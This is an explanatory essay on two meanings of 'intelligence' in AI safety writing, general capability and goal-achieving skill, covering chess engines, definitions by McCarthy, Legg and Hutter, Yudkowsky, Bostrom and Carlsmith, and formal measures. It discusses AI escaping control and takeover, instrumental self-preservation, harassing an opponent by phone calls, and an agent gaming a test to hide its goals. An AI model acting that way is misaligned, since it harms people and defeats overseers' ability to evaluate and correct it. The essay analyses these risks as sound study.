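# Does "intelligence" in AI safety mean general capability or skill at achieving goals?

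## The two meanings and why the difference matters

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the field's writing is about systems more intelligent than humans, where "intelligence" has two meanings. It can mean general capability, the ability to perform or learn well across many domains. It can also mean goal-achieving proficiency, skill at bringing about whatever outcome a system pursues, in one domain or many. The two usually occur together in humans, so people rarely need to distinguish them in everyday speech, but machines have often had a lot of one and very little of the other.

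### A chess engine and an ordinary person

Stockfish, a chess program, plays better than any human but can do nothing else. An average adult would lose to it every time, yet can cook, drive and read a contract, and could learn a new trade within a year or two. The adult is more intelligent if the word means breadth of ability, but Stockfish is more intelligent if it means success at a goal and the goal is to win at chess. More facts about either wouldn't settle the question, because the disagreement is about what the word means.

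People were already having this argument in 1996, when world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. According to a New York Times report on the match, which the Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, many cognitive scientists and philosophers thought the real question was what intelligence is.

After Deep Blue won the rematch a year later, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that it was unintelligent "because it is so narrow". It could win a game of chess, but it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. McDermott rejected the more common complaint that the machine only searched "blindly" through millions of move sequences. He thought any real explanation of intelligence, including the intelligence of brains, would break it down into small steps that are not themselves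 intelligent. He still granted that Deep Blue was a "little bit" intelligent because it knew a tremendous amount about one tiny area, so he gave some weight to success in a single domain.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two central figures in the debate about AI risk, note in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that people considered chess the epitome of intelligence until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. They think Deep Blue lacked generality, since it couldn't even play checkers. They compare such programs to animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but the beaver can't learn to build a hive, whereas a human can learn to do both by watching them.

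How general humans are is debatable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concede that people are better at some mental tasks than at others. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further, arguing that any one person can learn only a small subset of domains and that people can't easily copy their skills to each other. The average adult has a much broader range of skills than a chess engine, but that is weak evidence of generality because a chess engine can only play chess.

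Deep Blue also illustrates what skill at reaching a goal consists of. Chess has far too many positions for its programmers to have stored a good move for each one. If they had entered their own choices, the machine would have played no better than they did. To get a superhuman player, they had to give up predicting its moves. As Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain, they could still predict that those moves would tend to steer the board towards a win. An observer can be confident that a highly proficient system will reach its goal, even with no idea how it will do so.

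*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts the two qualities on separate scales. It proposes levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It grades performance by comparing a system with humans at a given task, and generality by the range of tasks at which the system reaches a given standard. Stockfish, which only plays chess, gets the top grade for performance but is classed as "narrow". ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, is classed as "general" but gets the lowest performance grade open to an AI system, because at most tasks it was only equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better. Language models have improved so much since then that this rating is out of date, but it still shows that a system can rank high on one scale and low on the other.

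Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models of the day were already AGI, because generality is the key property and the models had it. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code, but not reliably, doesn't yet perform well enough for its generality to qualify. Later work also treats efficacy and generality as separate qualities. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe AI agents along four dimensions: efficacy, generality, autonomy and goal complexity. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, they replace the choice between "narrow" and "general" with five levels based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

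The two meanings overlap. If a system has only one goal, its success at that goal is all there is to measure. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that once a system has several goals, anyone who equates intelligence with achieving goals must also consider how varied the goals are. Skill at achieving goals then starts to look a lot like general capability.

Even then, general capability concerns how well a system can do on tasks, whoever sets them, while proficiency concerns the outcomes the system itself pursues. The two coincide for Stockfish because winning is both its task and its goal. The definitions don't guarantee this for a broader system, which might do well on every task in an exam and then use the same abilities for something else.

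### The basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a woman driving home from work. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) uses the word similarly for AI systems that actively pursue goals. A toaster is not an agent because its purpose, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe, exists only in the designer's mind, and the toaster may set fire to a cloth left inside it.

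The environment is whatever the agent can observe and affect. For the driver, that includes the road and the other cars.

A domain is a field of related tasks, such as driving or cooking. The borders between domains are not always obvious, even in chess. In 2020 the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite starting two pawns down. Yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* presents a locked position that people can easily see is a draw but that another engine, Stockfish, scores as a clear win for White. Stockfish has mastered chess if chess is a single domain, but if judging strange positions is a domain of its own, Stockfish has not mastered that one.

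An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps with another goal. The driver wants an evening with her children for its own sake, but she stops for petrol because she won't get home without it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filling out a tax return, which people don't normally have a drive to do, but which averts trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want. Survival can be instrumental too, since a machine might place no value on its own existence and still have a reason to keep running, because it can do more for a future goal if it is still there to act.

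An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. Suppose the driver's navigation app ranks routes by time alone and sends her down an icy farm track to save two minutes. Its makers wanted routes to be both quick and safe. The app is misaligned but not incompetent, since it found the fastest route. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that programmers know this kind of risk well, under the slogan "be careful what you wish for". They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's name for it, the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too.

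### The argument for AI risk in outline

Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument that AI threatens human survival to two premises and a conclusion. Slightly reworded, it goes like this:

- Premise 1: Superintelligent AI is a real possibility, and it would escape human control.
- Premise 2: Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI endangers the existence of humanity.

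The argument needs both premises. If a superintelligent AI were certain to act ethically, people could lose control of it without being harmed. Premise 2, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, implies that a system's intelligence does not indicate its goals, so superintelligence would not guarantee ethical behavior.

The argument still has a gap, because a system that could have any goal might have a harmless one. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a longer map of the same argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes two further claims. The first is that a superintelligence would be able to take control of any resource on Earth, including humans. The second, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain instrumental goals, such as staying in existence. Given these claims, even a goal unrelated to people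 could put a system in conflict with them.

Premise 1 and the conclusion use the word "superintelligent", while premise 2 refers to levels of intelligence. The argument is valid only if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, and Müller and Cannon argue that it doesn't.

### Machines beyond human level

The meaning in premise 1 is easier to pin down. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected such machines to design all later machines one day, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. This conclusion is a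 large part of why premise 1 includes a loss of control. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Müller and Cannon quote the full passage, including this condition.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a mind whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". This is now the definition that writers cite most often.

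Both definitions require very high performance across many domains. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) explained that Bostrom's definition needs this breadth because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. Without that requirement, a pocket calculator would count. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the calculator as an example of a "savant", its word for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one domain or a few. *AI as IA* (2025) instead uses Bostrom's phrase, "domain-specific" superintelligence, and gives Deep Blue as an example. Stockfish fits either label, so it is not the kind of machine that premise 1 is about.

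Good's definition is stricter than Bostrom's. According to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), it requires the machine to far surpass every human in every intellectual domain, so a single remaining human speciality would disqualify it. Bostrom's "virtually" allows some exceptions. A diagram in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* shows a hypothetical superintelligence that beats humans in only 17 of 20 domains.

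Danger may not require so much breadth. *Human ≠ AGI* holds that an AI system could be dangerous if it were superior to humans in just a few strategic domains. If so, a system could be a threat long before it counted as superintelligent under Good's or Bostrom's definition.

Neither definition specifies what goals the machine would pursue. Good treats docility as a separate condition, so a machine could meet his definition without being docile.

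Three questions follow. The first is what writers on AI risk mean by "intelligence" when they use it without the "super", since the definitions above cover premise 1 but not premise 2. The second is whether breadth and proficiency go together in real systems. Stockfish shows that a system can have proficiency without breadth, but if the two tend to rise together in the most advanced systems, switching between the two meanings may do little harm. The third is whether either determines a system's goals. If enough breadth brought good goals with it, premise 2 would be false for the machines that premise 1 describes. If it doesn't, a system could become better at reaching an outcome that its makers never wanted.

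## What AI safety writers say they mean

A published definition of "intelligence" is good evidence of which of the two meanings a writer has in mind when they think about it carefully. It is weaker evidence of how the writer later uses the word, since people drift from their own definitions, and it can't show which meaning is correct.

### Goals in dictionaries and in AI research

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter believed it was the largest such collection.

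Ten of the 18 definitions from AI researchers mention goals or "ends", but none of the 18 dictionary and group definitions does. Most of the latter describe intelligence as an ability to learn, reason, understand or adapt to new situations, and 52 experts signed a statement describing it as "a very general mental capability".

The psychologist Cyril Burt thought of intelligence as a general capacity that enters into everything a child says, does or thinks, and he wanted tests to rule out the effects of zeal and hard work. Robert Sternberg, also a psychologist, defined it as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life, which might be good grades for one person and success at basketball for another. Burt's definition is close to general capability and Sternberg's is close to skill at achieving goals, so the ambiguity is older than the debate about AI risk.

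Legg and Hutter found three features that many of the definitions share. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They argue that this statement doesn't need to mention learning and understanding, because an agent needs both to succeed in many environments.

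This sentence is a compound of the two meanings. The goals come from proficiency and the wide range of environments comes from general capability. (Legg and Hutter also turned it into a formula, which the next section explains.)

Legg and Hutter's definition reflects less of a consensus than their method suggests. Of the ten AI definitions that mention goals, only four clearly require success in a range of environments, or five if Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's phrase "in any real situation" counts. One of the four is Legg and Hutter's own. They had published their formal measure a year earlier, so they already had a definition when they looked for common features.

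John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was among those who defined intelligence without mentioning breadth. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition doesn't require someone who is good at achieving one kind of goal to be good at anything else. The word "computational" excludes other things that help people achieve their goals, such as strong arms or a large bank balance, so these don't make anyone more intelligent on McCarthy's definition.

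McCarthy also denied that intelligence is a single thing that a machine either has or lacks. He thought it consisted of many mechanisms, only some of which researchers knew how to program, and he would call a program "somewhat intelligent" if it did impressive work with those. For the same reason, he was wary of judging machines by human intelligence tests. Children's ability to repeat back a long string of digits correlates well with their other intellectual abilities, but even a very limited computer can do this easily, so it isn't evidence of what else the computer can do.

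### Definitions in the literature on AI risk

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, rejected most of the definitions Legg and Hutter had collected. He called those from dictionaries and psychologists "mere black boxes containing human parts". He objected, roughly, that words like "reasoning" and "understanding" name things human minds do without explaining what those things accomplish, which is of little use to someone trying to build a different kind of mind. He found several of the AI researchers' definitions much closer to his own, which was "efficient cross-domain optimization".

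Each part of Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization" adds a requirement. "Optimization" means steering the future towards outcomes the system prefers, so it covers goals. "Cross-domain" covers breadth. Yudkowsky included "efficient" because he didn't want a definition that made natural selection look as intelligent as human engineers. Evolution has produced an enormous variety of organisms, but it took billions of years and an astronomical number of trials. He thought engineers with the same time and as many experiments would produce far better designs than biology has.

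Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing what a system achieves by the resources it uses. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this was too crude, and Yudkowsky largely agreed. If one mind uses twice the computing power of another and gets twice the result, the two may not be equally well designed, because the second half of the result may be much harder to get than the first. Yudkowsky settled for the more modest claim that one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, which ranks only some pairs of minds.

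Bostrom's 2012 paper on the motivation of advanced AI, the source of the orthogonality thesis, defines intelligence with much less emphasis on breadth. Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends "in general". He chose this meaning because he wanted to predict what different kinds of systems would do. A system could fall short of every standard of moral or prudential good sense and still strongly influence the world, so he left those standards out. The words "in general" suggest breadth, but Bostrom also writes that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain.

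Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. This definition doesn't specify how many kinds of objective there must be.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, by contrast, leaves goals out of his definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) starts from the control that humans have over their surroundings, with Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider among its examples. Carlsmith attributes this control to a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and calls the cluster "intelligence". In a footnote, he adds that he does not mean anything like "optimization power" or "achieving objectives". He accepts that intelligence in this sense has many dimensions but doesn't think this rules out comparisons, just as a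 mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

Carlsmith says that his argument depends very little on the term "intelligence", and the argument confirms this. Where other writers would say "superintelligent", he lists three properties. The system has advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. And it models the world accurately enough to predict what it would gain from having power over people. A system could have the capabilities without pursuing any objectives, so the argument needs a separate premise about whether people will build systems with all three properties.

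The most recent definition from the writers most worried about AI again leaves out breadth. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of intelligence is intelligent, whatever is inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares divide this work into prediction and steering.

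Prediction is anticipating what will happen, and steering is bringing about a chosen outcome. The writers' examples of each are narrow. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual can, and the chess engine Stockfish steers a game towards checkmate. Each counts as performing one of the functions of intelligence within its domain.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate prediction from steering because people can judge a prediction just by checking whether it came true, but can't judge how well an agent steered without knowing where it was trying to go. Suppose Alice hates pineapple pizza and Bob likes it. A pineapple pizza on the table is a failure if Alice ordered it and a success if Bob did.

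In practice, prediction and steering are hard to separate. A physicist who wants to predict how matter behaves has to design an experiment, build the apparatus and change the plan if the magnets turn out to be too weak, all of which is steering. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should expect to build a superintelligence that only predicts.

| Source | What "intelligence" is | Requires goals? | Requires breadth? |
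|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | The computational part of the ability to achieve goals | Yes | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Ability to achieve goals in many environments | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom (2012) | Skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends | Yes | Only by implication |
| Russell (2019) | Acting in ways likely to achieve one's objectives | Yes | No |
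| Carlsmith | A loose cluster of cognitive abilities | No | Several abilities, but no set range of domains |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Prediction and steering | Yes, for steering | No |

Nearly every writer in the table defines intelligence in terms of goals, but only some require breadth. Those who leave breadth out of "intelligence" tend to add it with a prefix or an adjective. Bostrom's "superintelligence" requires breadth (see the previous section), and so does Yudkowsky's "general intelligence". If these longer terms are counted too, the most common definition is skill at achieving goals across many domains.

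People also readily define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many different goals in many different environments, a slight rewording of Legg and Hutter's definition. They add that this ability is a matter of degree, because even a very simple system can achieve some goals in some environments and no finite system can achieve every goal in every environment.

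The definitions also differ on whose goals count, which the table doesn't show. When Yudkowsky proposed his definition, a reader imagined a machine that spends time with its user, works out what the user wants and recommends a nearly ideal plan. This machine is very good at finding means to ends, but it isn't steering the world towards goals of its own. McCarthy's definition covers it because he doesn't specify whose goals an agent has to achieve. Russell's wording fits it less well because it refers to the machine's own objectives. The difference matters for risk because people who test AI systems mostly measure how well the systems achieve goals that the testers set.

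### What breadth adds to proficiency

In 2007 McCarthy called computers' weakness at the board game Go "scandalous" and predicted that AI research would overcome it sooner or later. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo to explain what a narrow system lacks. AlphaGo steers the board towards positions that count as a win, but it can only plan in terms of legal Go moves. It can't make a win more likely by telephoning its opponent, Lee Sedol, in the middle of the night so that he plays badly the next day, because it has no information about telephones or people and no way to acquire any.

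A general system with the same goal could come up with a plan to disturb its opponent's sleep with phone calls by learning a series of facts. It might learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when they are tired, that interrupted sleep tires them, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. Each fact belongs to a different domain, and the plan needs all of them.

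Breadth therefore lets a system reach more goals and gives it new ways to reach the goal it already has. The result of a real game of Go depends on the moves, but also on how the players slept, what prize money they are playing for and whether the computer stays switched on. A narrow player can use only the moves. Similarly, anyone who wants to be very good at getting rich will need to understand a lot more than money. So when the goal is in the real world, a definition that requires only skill at achieving goals is closer than it looks to one that also requires breadth.

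Yudkowsky wanted his definition of intelligence to give credit for achieving a goal by means that the rules of a game would forbid. Taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is cheating in chess, but he points out that in most real situations no rule forbids the equivalent move, and people call it creative. The makers of a Go program would presumably give less credit for a win by such means, since they wanted a program that wins by playing Go.

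The hypothetical example shows what a broad system could do with a goal like AlphaGo's, but not whether any real system would.

Yudkowsky distinguishes generality in this sense from human-level ability. Humans are the only known example of a mind that can learn so many domains, which makes it easy to confuse the two. Evolution also gave people special talents for walking, throwing and outwitting each other. A machine could lack these talents and be weaker than a human overall, yet still learn domains its makers never thought of. It could also be more general than humans. People write computer programs with brains that evolved for other purposes, and Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own code might give itself abilities designed for programming.

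Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel draws the same distinction. He thinks writers concentrate on "human-level" AI because it is a more concrete target, which makes systems easier to evaluate and compare. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider the target arbitrary, because humans are good at the tasks and environments they care about, a tiny share of those that exist. For example, humans can't talk to dolphins by echolocation, and nearly all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be "strange", combining superhuman ability with surprising errors, sometimes within the same domain.

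The compound definition requires a wide range of goals and environments but doesn't specify which ones or how much each should count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any way of weighting them into a single score, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This is a minor problem when one system is better than another at nearly everything, but a serious one when a system proves theorems better than any human and also fails at something a child can do, because whether that system is "more intelligent than humans" depends on the weights.

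### Dropping the word

Some AI safety researchers would rather not use the word "intelligence" when they discuss catastrophic risk. They propose "capabilities" or "competence" instead, and "super-competence" in place of "superintelligence". Their main reason is that "intelligence" starts arguments unrelated to risk. People associate it with consciousness or human emotions, and when a machine does something impressive they often object that it doesn't show "real" understanding. A system that can plan, manipulate people and do scientific research may be dangerous whether or not it understands anything in that sense.

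They also think that "intelligence" suggests the wrong abilities. The word makes people picture someone very good at maths, but someone very good at politics might better illustrate what would let a machine overpower humans.

One problem with the new word, "capabilities", is that it sounds like a list from which developers can pick the items they want. If the danger is that an AI will be capable of deception, an obvious response is to build one that isn't. People who say "intelligence" can answer that many of these abilities depend on the same underlying skills, so a system that is good at modelling the world and planning will probably be able to deceive as well. One defender of the proposal replied that the leading companies are not picking from a list, because they are openly trying to build AI that is highly capable at everything. Another suggestion was to use several phrases, including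 "cognitive ability", so that a reader who finds a claim convincing in one wording and doubtful in another will notice the confusion.

"Competence" is also not an exact substitute for "intelligence". *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* points out that most agents could achieve far fewer goals if they lost their legs, though their minds would be as good as before. In the essay's terms, they would lose competence but not intelligence. Companies can likewise be more competent than individuals in many domains, but according to the essay, that is a poor reason to regard them as superintelligent. On this usage, replacing "intelligence" with "competence" changes the subject from the mind to the mind plus everything it can use.

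Capability may be the right subject for discussions of risk, but replacing "intelligent" with "highly capable" doesn't separate the two meanings. "Highly capable" can still describe a system that does well on many tasks or one that is good at achieving its goals. Carlsmith's approach of listing the properties separately is clearer than changing the word.

### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is. He gave the compound definition, the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

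Patel doesn't think a narrower definition of intelligence links it to power either. If intelligence is skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and physicists don't run the world. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel suspects that games like Go and Diplomacy have misled people about this, because their designers removed nearly everything except strategic reasoning.

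Patel's best example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but gained very little from his talent. He died poor and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. Patel thinks that having a lot of people like Trevithick helped Britain build a global empire. He supports this with the economist Garett Jones's work, which finds that IQ correlates only modestly with income for individuals but strongly with outcomes for whole nations. The national comparison is the weaker part of the case, since richer countries also have better schools and healthcare, which can raise test scores.

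Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doesn't think skill at those tasks has much to do with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone.

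The objection assumes that what people have achieved measures their ability to achieve it. But Stalin had a party, a secret police force and eventually a very large army. Yudkowsky's rule of comparing minds with the same resources already excludes such advantages, so the fair comparison is between Stalin and someone else in his position. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" excludes them too.

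The right starting point for that comparison isn't obvious. If it starts in 1940, the Soviet state accounts for most of what Stalin could do. He had no such advantage in his youth, so if it starts then, his rise over better-placed rivals looks like evidence of real skill. But that is a single case, and with slightly different luck another ambitious revolutionary might have come out on top. The compound definition also requires success in a wide range of environments, and Stalin's career shows what he could do in only one, where there was a Bolshevik party to rise through.

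Others who replied to Patel agree that power and intelligence are different but think they are related. They say power also depends on charisma, appetite for risk and wanting power, so the most powerful person needn't be the most intelligent, even if intelligence helps a great deal. One reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another was willing to bet that ten more IQ points would have made Trump worse at gaining power, because his appeal rests on instinct and he would have paused to think. Neither offered data. The first question still shows why comparing very powerful people with brilliant physicists is a poor test, since both groups already have whatever minimum intelligence the job requires.

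In the reply most relevant to AI, a reader of the Patel essay pointed out that anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of one model. Human power requires planning, social skill and physical control. One person rarely has all three, so people have to combine them through institutions. An AI with the right training might have a physicist's grasp of theory and a politician's feel for people, and its copies could pursue the same goals together.

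Carlsmith anticipated part of this argument. He notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, and that AI agents could form groups too. Human abilities limit what human companies can do, and human values guide them to some extent, but neither would constrain a company staffed entirely by AI. Patel's automated firms are therefore less reassuring than they sound, since a firm made up of thousands of copies of one system may be exactly what the people he disagrees with fear. But this reply assumes that the copies have goals, that they share them and that those goals conflict with ours, none of which follows from being able to run many copies of a model.

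Patel's objection is compatible with the compound definition if "ability" means what an agent could do from a given starting point, but it undermines the common inference that a system which gets better at science and coding must also be getting better at getting what it wants in the world. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. To gain control, an AI system would also need access, money and the cooperation of people or other machines, and anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain how the system would get them.

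## Formal measures of intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition does not specify which environments count or how much weight each one gets, so anyone who turns it into a formula has to choose. A formula is therefore good evidence of what a definition commits its authors to, but not of whether they chose well. Most such formulas describe idealised agents, so applying them to a real AI system requires further assumptions.

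### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute scale of intelligence, so they didn't model their measure on IQ. An IQ score compares a person with a population, but some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others, and every advance in technology would change the population. They found a better model in experiments on animals. Experimenters can't explain a task to a rat, so they reward it with food when it does what they want. Legg and Hutter's measure likewise uses rewards to test machines.

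Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describe an agent and an environment that take turns. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment can send "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0. An agent that controlled the heating would have to discover that "warm" brings the highest reward and then keep the temperature there.

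An agent's success in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect. Comparing agents this way requires deciding how much early rewards count relative to later ones, as another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. Suppose the reward always equals the agent's last action, which is either 0 or 1. One agent acts at random. The other plays 0 for 100 turns, plays 1 until turn 5,000 and then acts at random too. After 100 turns the random agent has about 50 points and the other has none. By turn 5,000 the totals are about 2,500 and 4,900, and in the very long run their average rewards per turn are the same. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing how to weight early and late rewards by admitting only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so the weighting is already part of each environment.

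The formula adds up the agent's success across environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning any that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. K(μ) is the environment's description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024.

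Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. They point to Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people see a sequence of shapes and choose the one that comes next. Many answers would fit some rule, but the correct one continues the simplest pattern.

A toy version has three environments whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A generalist that scores 0.5 in all three gets 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. A specialist that scores 1 in the environment with weight 1/8 and 0 in the others gets 0.125. But a specialist in the environment with weight 1/2 would get 0.5 and beat the generalist.

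Universal intelligence captures both meanings of the word, since V measures proficiency and the sum measures breadth. But it combines them into one number with no separate bonus for breadth, so a specialist can score higher than a generalist if the environments it does well in carry enough weight.

### Who chooses the weights

The length of a description depends on the language used. The rules of chess take many lines in an ordinary programming language, but only one in a language with a built-in command for chess. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that determines which programs are short.

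The choice of machine can greatly change the weights Legg and Hutter assign to environments. A translator program can convert any description from one machine's language to another's, so description lengths on the two machines differ by at most the length of the translator. For many purposes this difference hardly matters, but in Legg and Hutter's measure each extra bit of description length halves an environment's weight. If the translator is 100 bits long, the weight can change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

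In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) proved that an agent following any rule a computer can follow, even one as foolish as always pressing the same button, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. They used a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where any departure from the rule permanently ends the reward. This is an extreme version of the specialist's rise from 1/8 to 1/2. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an optimal agent, can score close to the minimum if its designer and its judge use different reference machines. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Hutter himself helped define, is "entirely subjective".

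The obvious defence is that nobody would choose a machine with foolish behaviour built into it. Shane Legg and Joel Veness relied on a similar argument in 2011, when they built a working approximation of the measure. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so they tested simple learning agents on randomly sampled programs in a very basic programming language. That language is a sensible choice of machine, but a person still has to choose it. Counting every environment equally wouldn't avoid the problem, because by the "no free lunch" theorems no agent would then beat any other on average.

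So the formula is still open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that several plausible weightings give very different rankings. In their 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter observe that different cultures value different mental abilities, which may make a truly objective comparison of people's intelligence impossible. They say their own definition faces the same weighting problem.

### Where the reward comes from

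An agent's goal in this framework is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter regard this as flexible because reward might come from winning a game in one environment and from solving a puzzle in another. Setting an agent a new test requires only specifying a new environment.

Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment supply the reward is artificial, because a universe doesn't itself assign rewards to particular agents. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain comes from the person's own body, so perhaps the reward belongs inside the agent. But an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the measure meaningless. Legg and Hutter say that the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For convenience,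 they make this system part of the environment.

Universal intelligence measures how well an agent can pursue goals that others set for it. It doesn't measure what the agent would pursue if the reward signal stopped. A brilliant agent that cared only about collecting stamps and ignored the reward would score low, possibly as low as an agent too limited to work out how to earn any. Legg and Hutter note a milder version of this problem in animal research, where an experimenter can't easily tell whether an animal failed to solve the task or never learned what the task was. If the stamp collector saw some advantage in doing well on the test, it might collect reward diligently and get a very high score, which would not reveal its interest in stamps any more than the low score would.

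### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, starts from the agent's own preferences. He set it out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), written at about the same time as his definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the outcomes that could have happened.
2. Rank them from best to worst by the agent's preferences.
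3. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent reached.
4. Count how many times you would have to halve the full set to get down to that share. This number is the agent's optimisation power in bits.

An agent scores 1 bit if it reaches an outcome in the best half of possible outcomes. Each additional bit halves that fraction, so 10 bits means an outcome in the best 1/1024, and 20 bits means one in roughly the best millionth.

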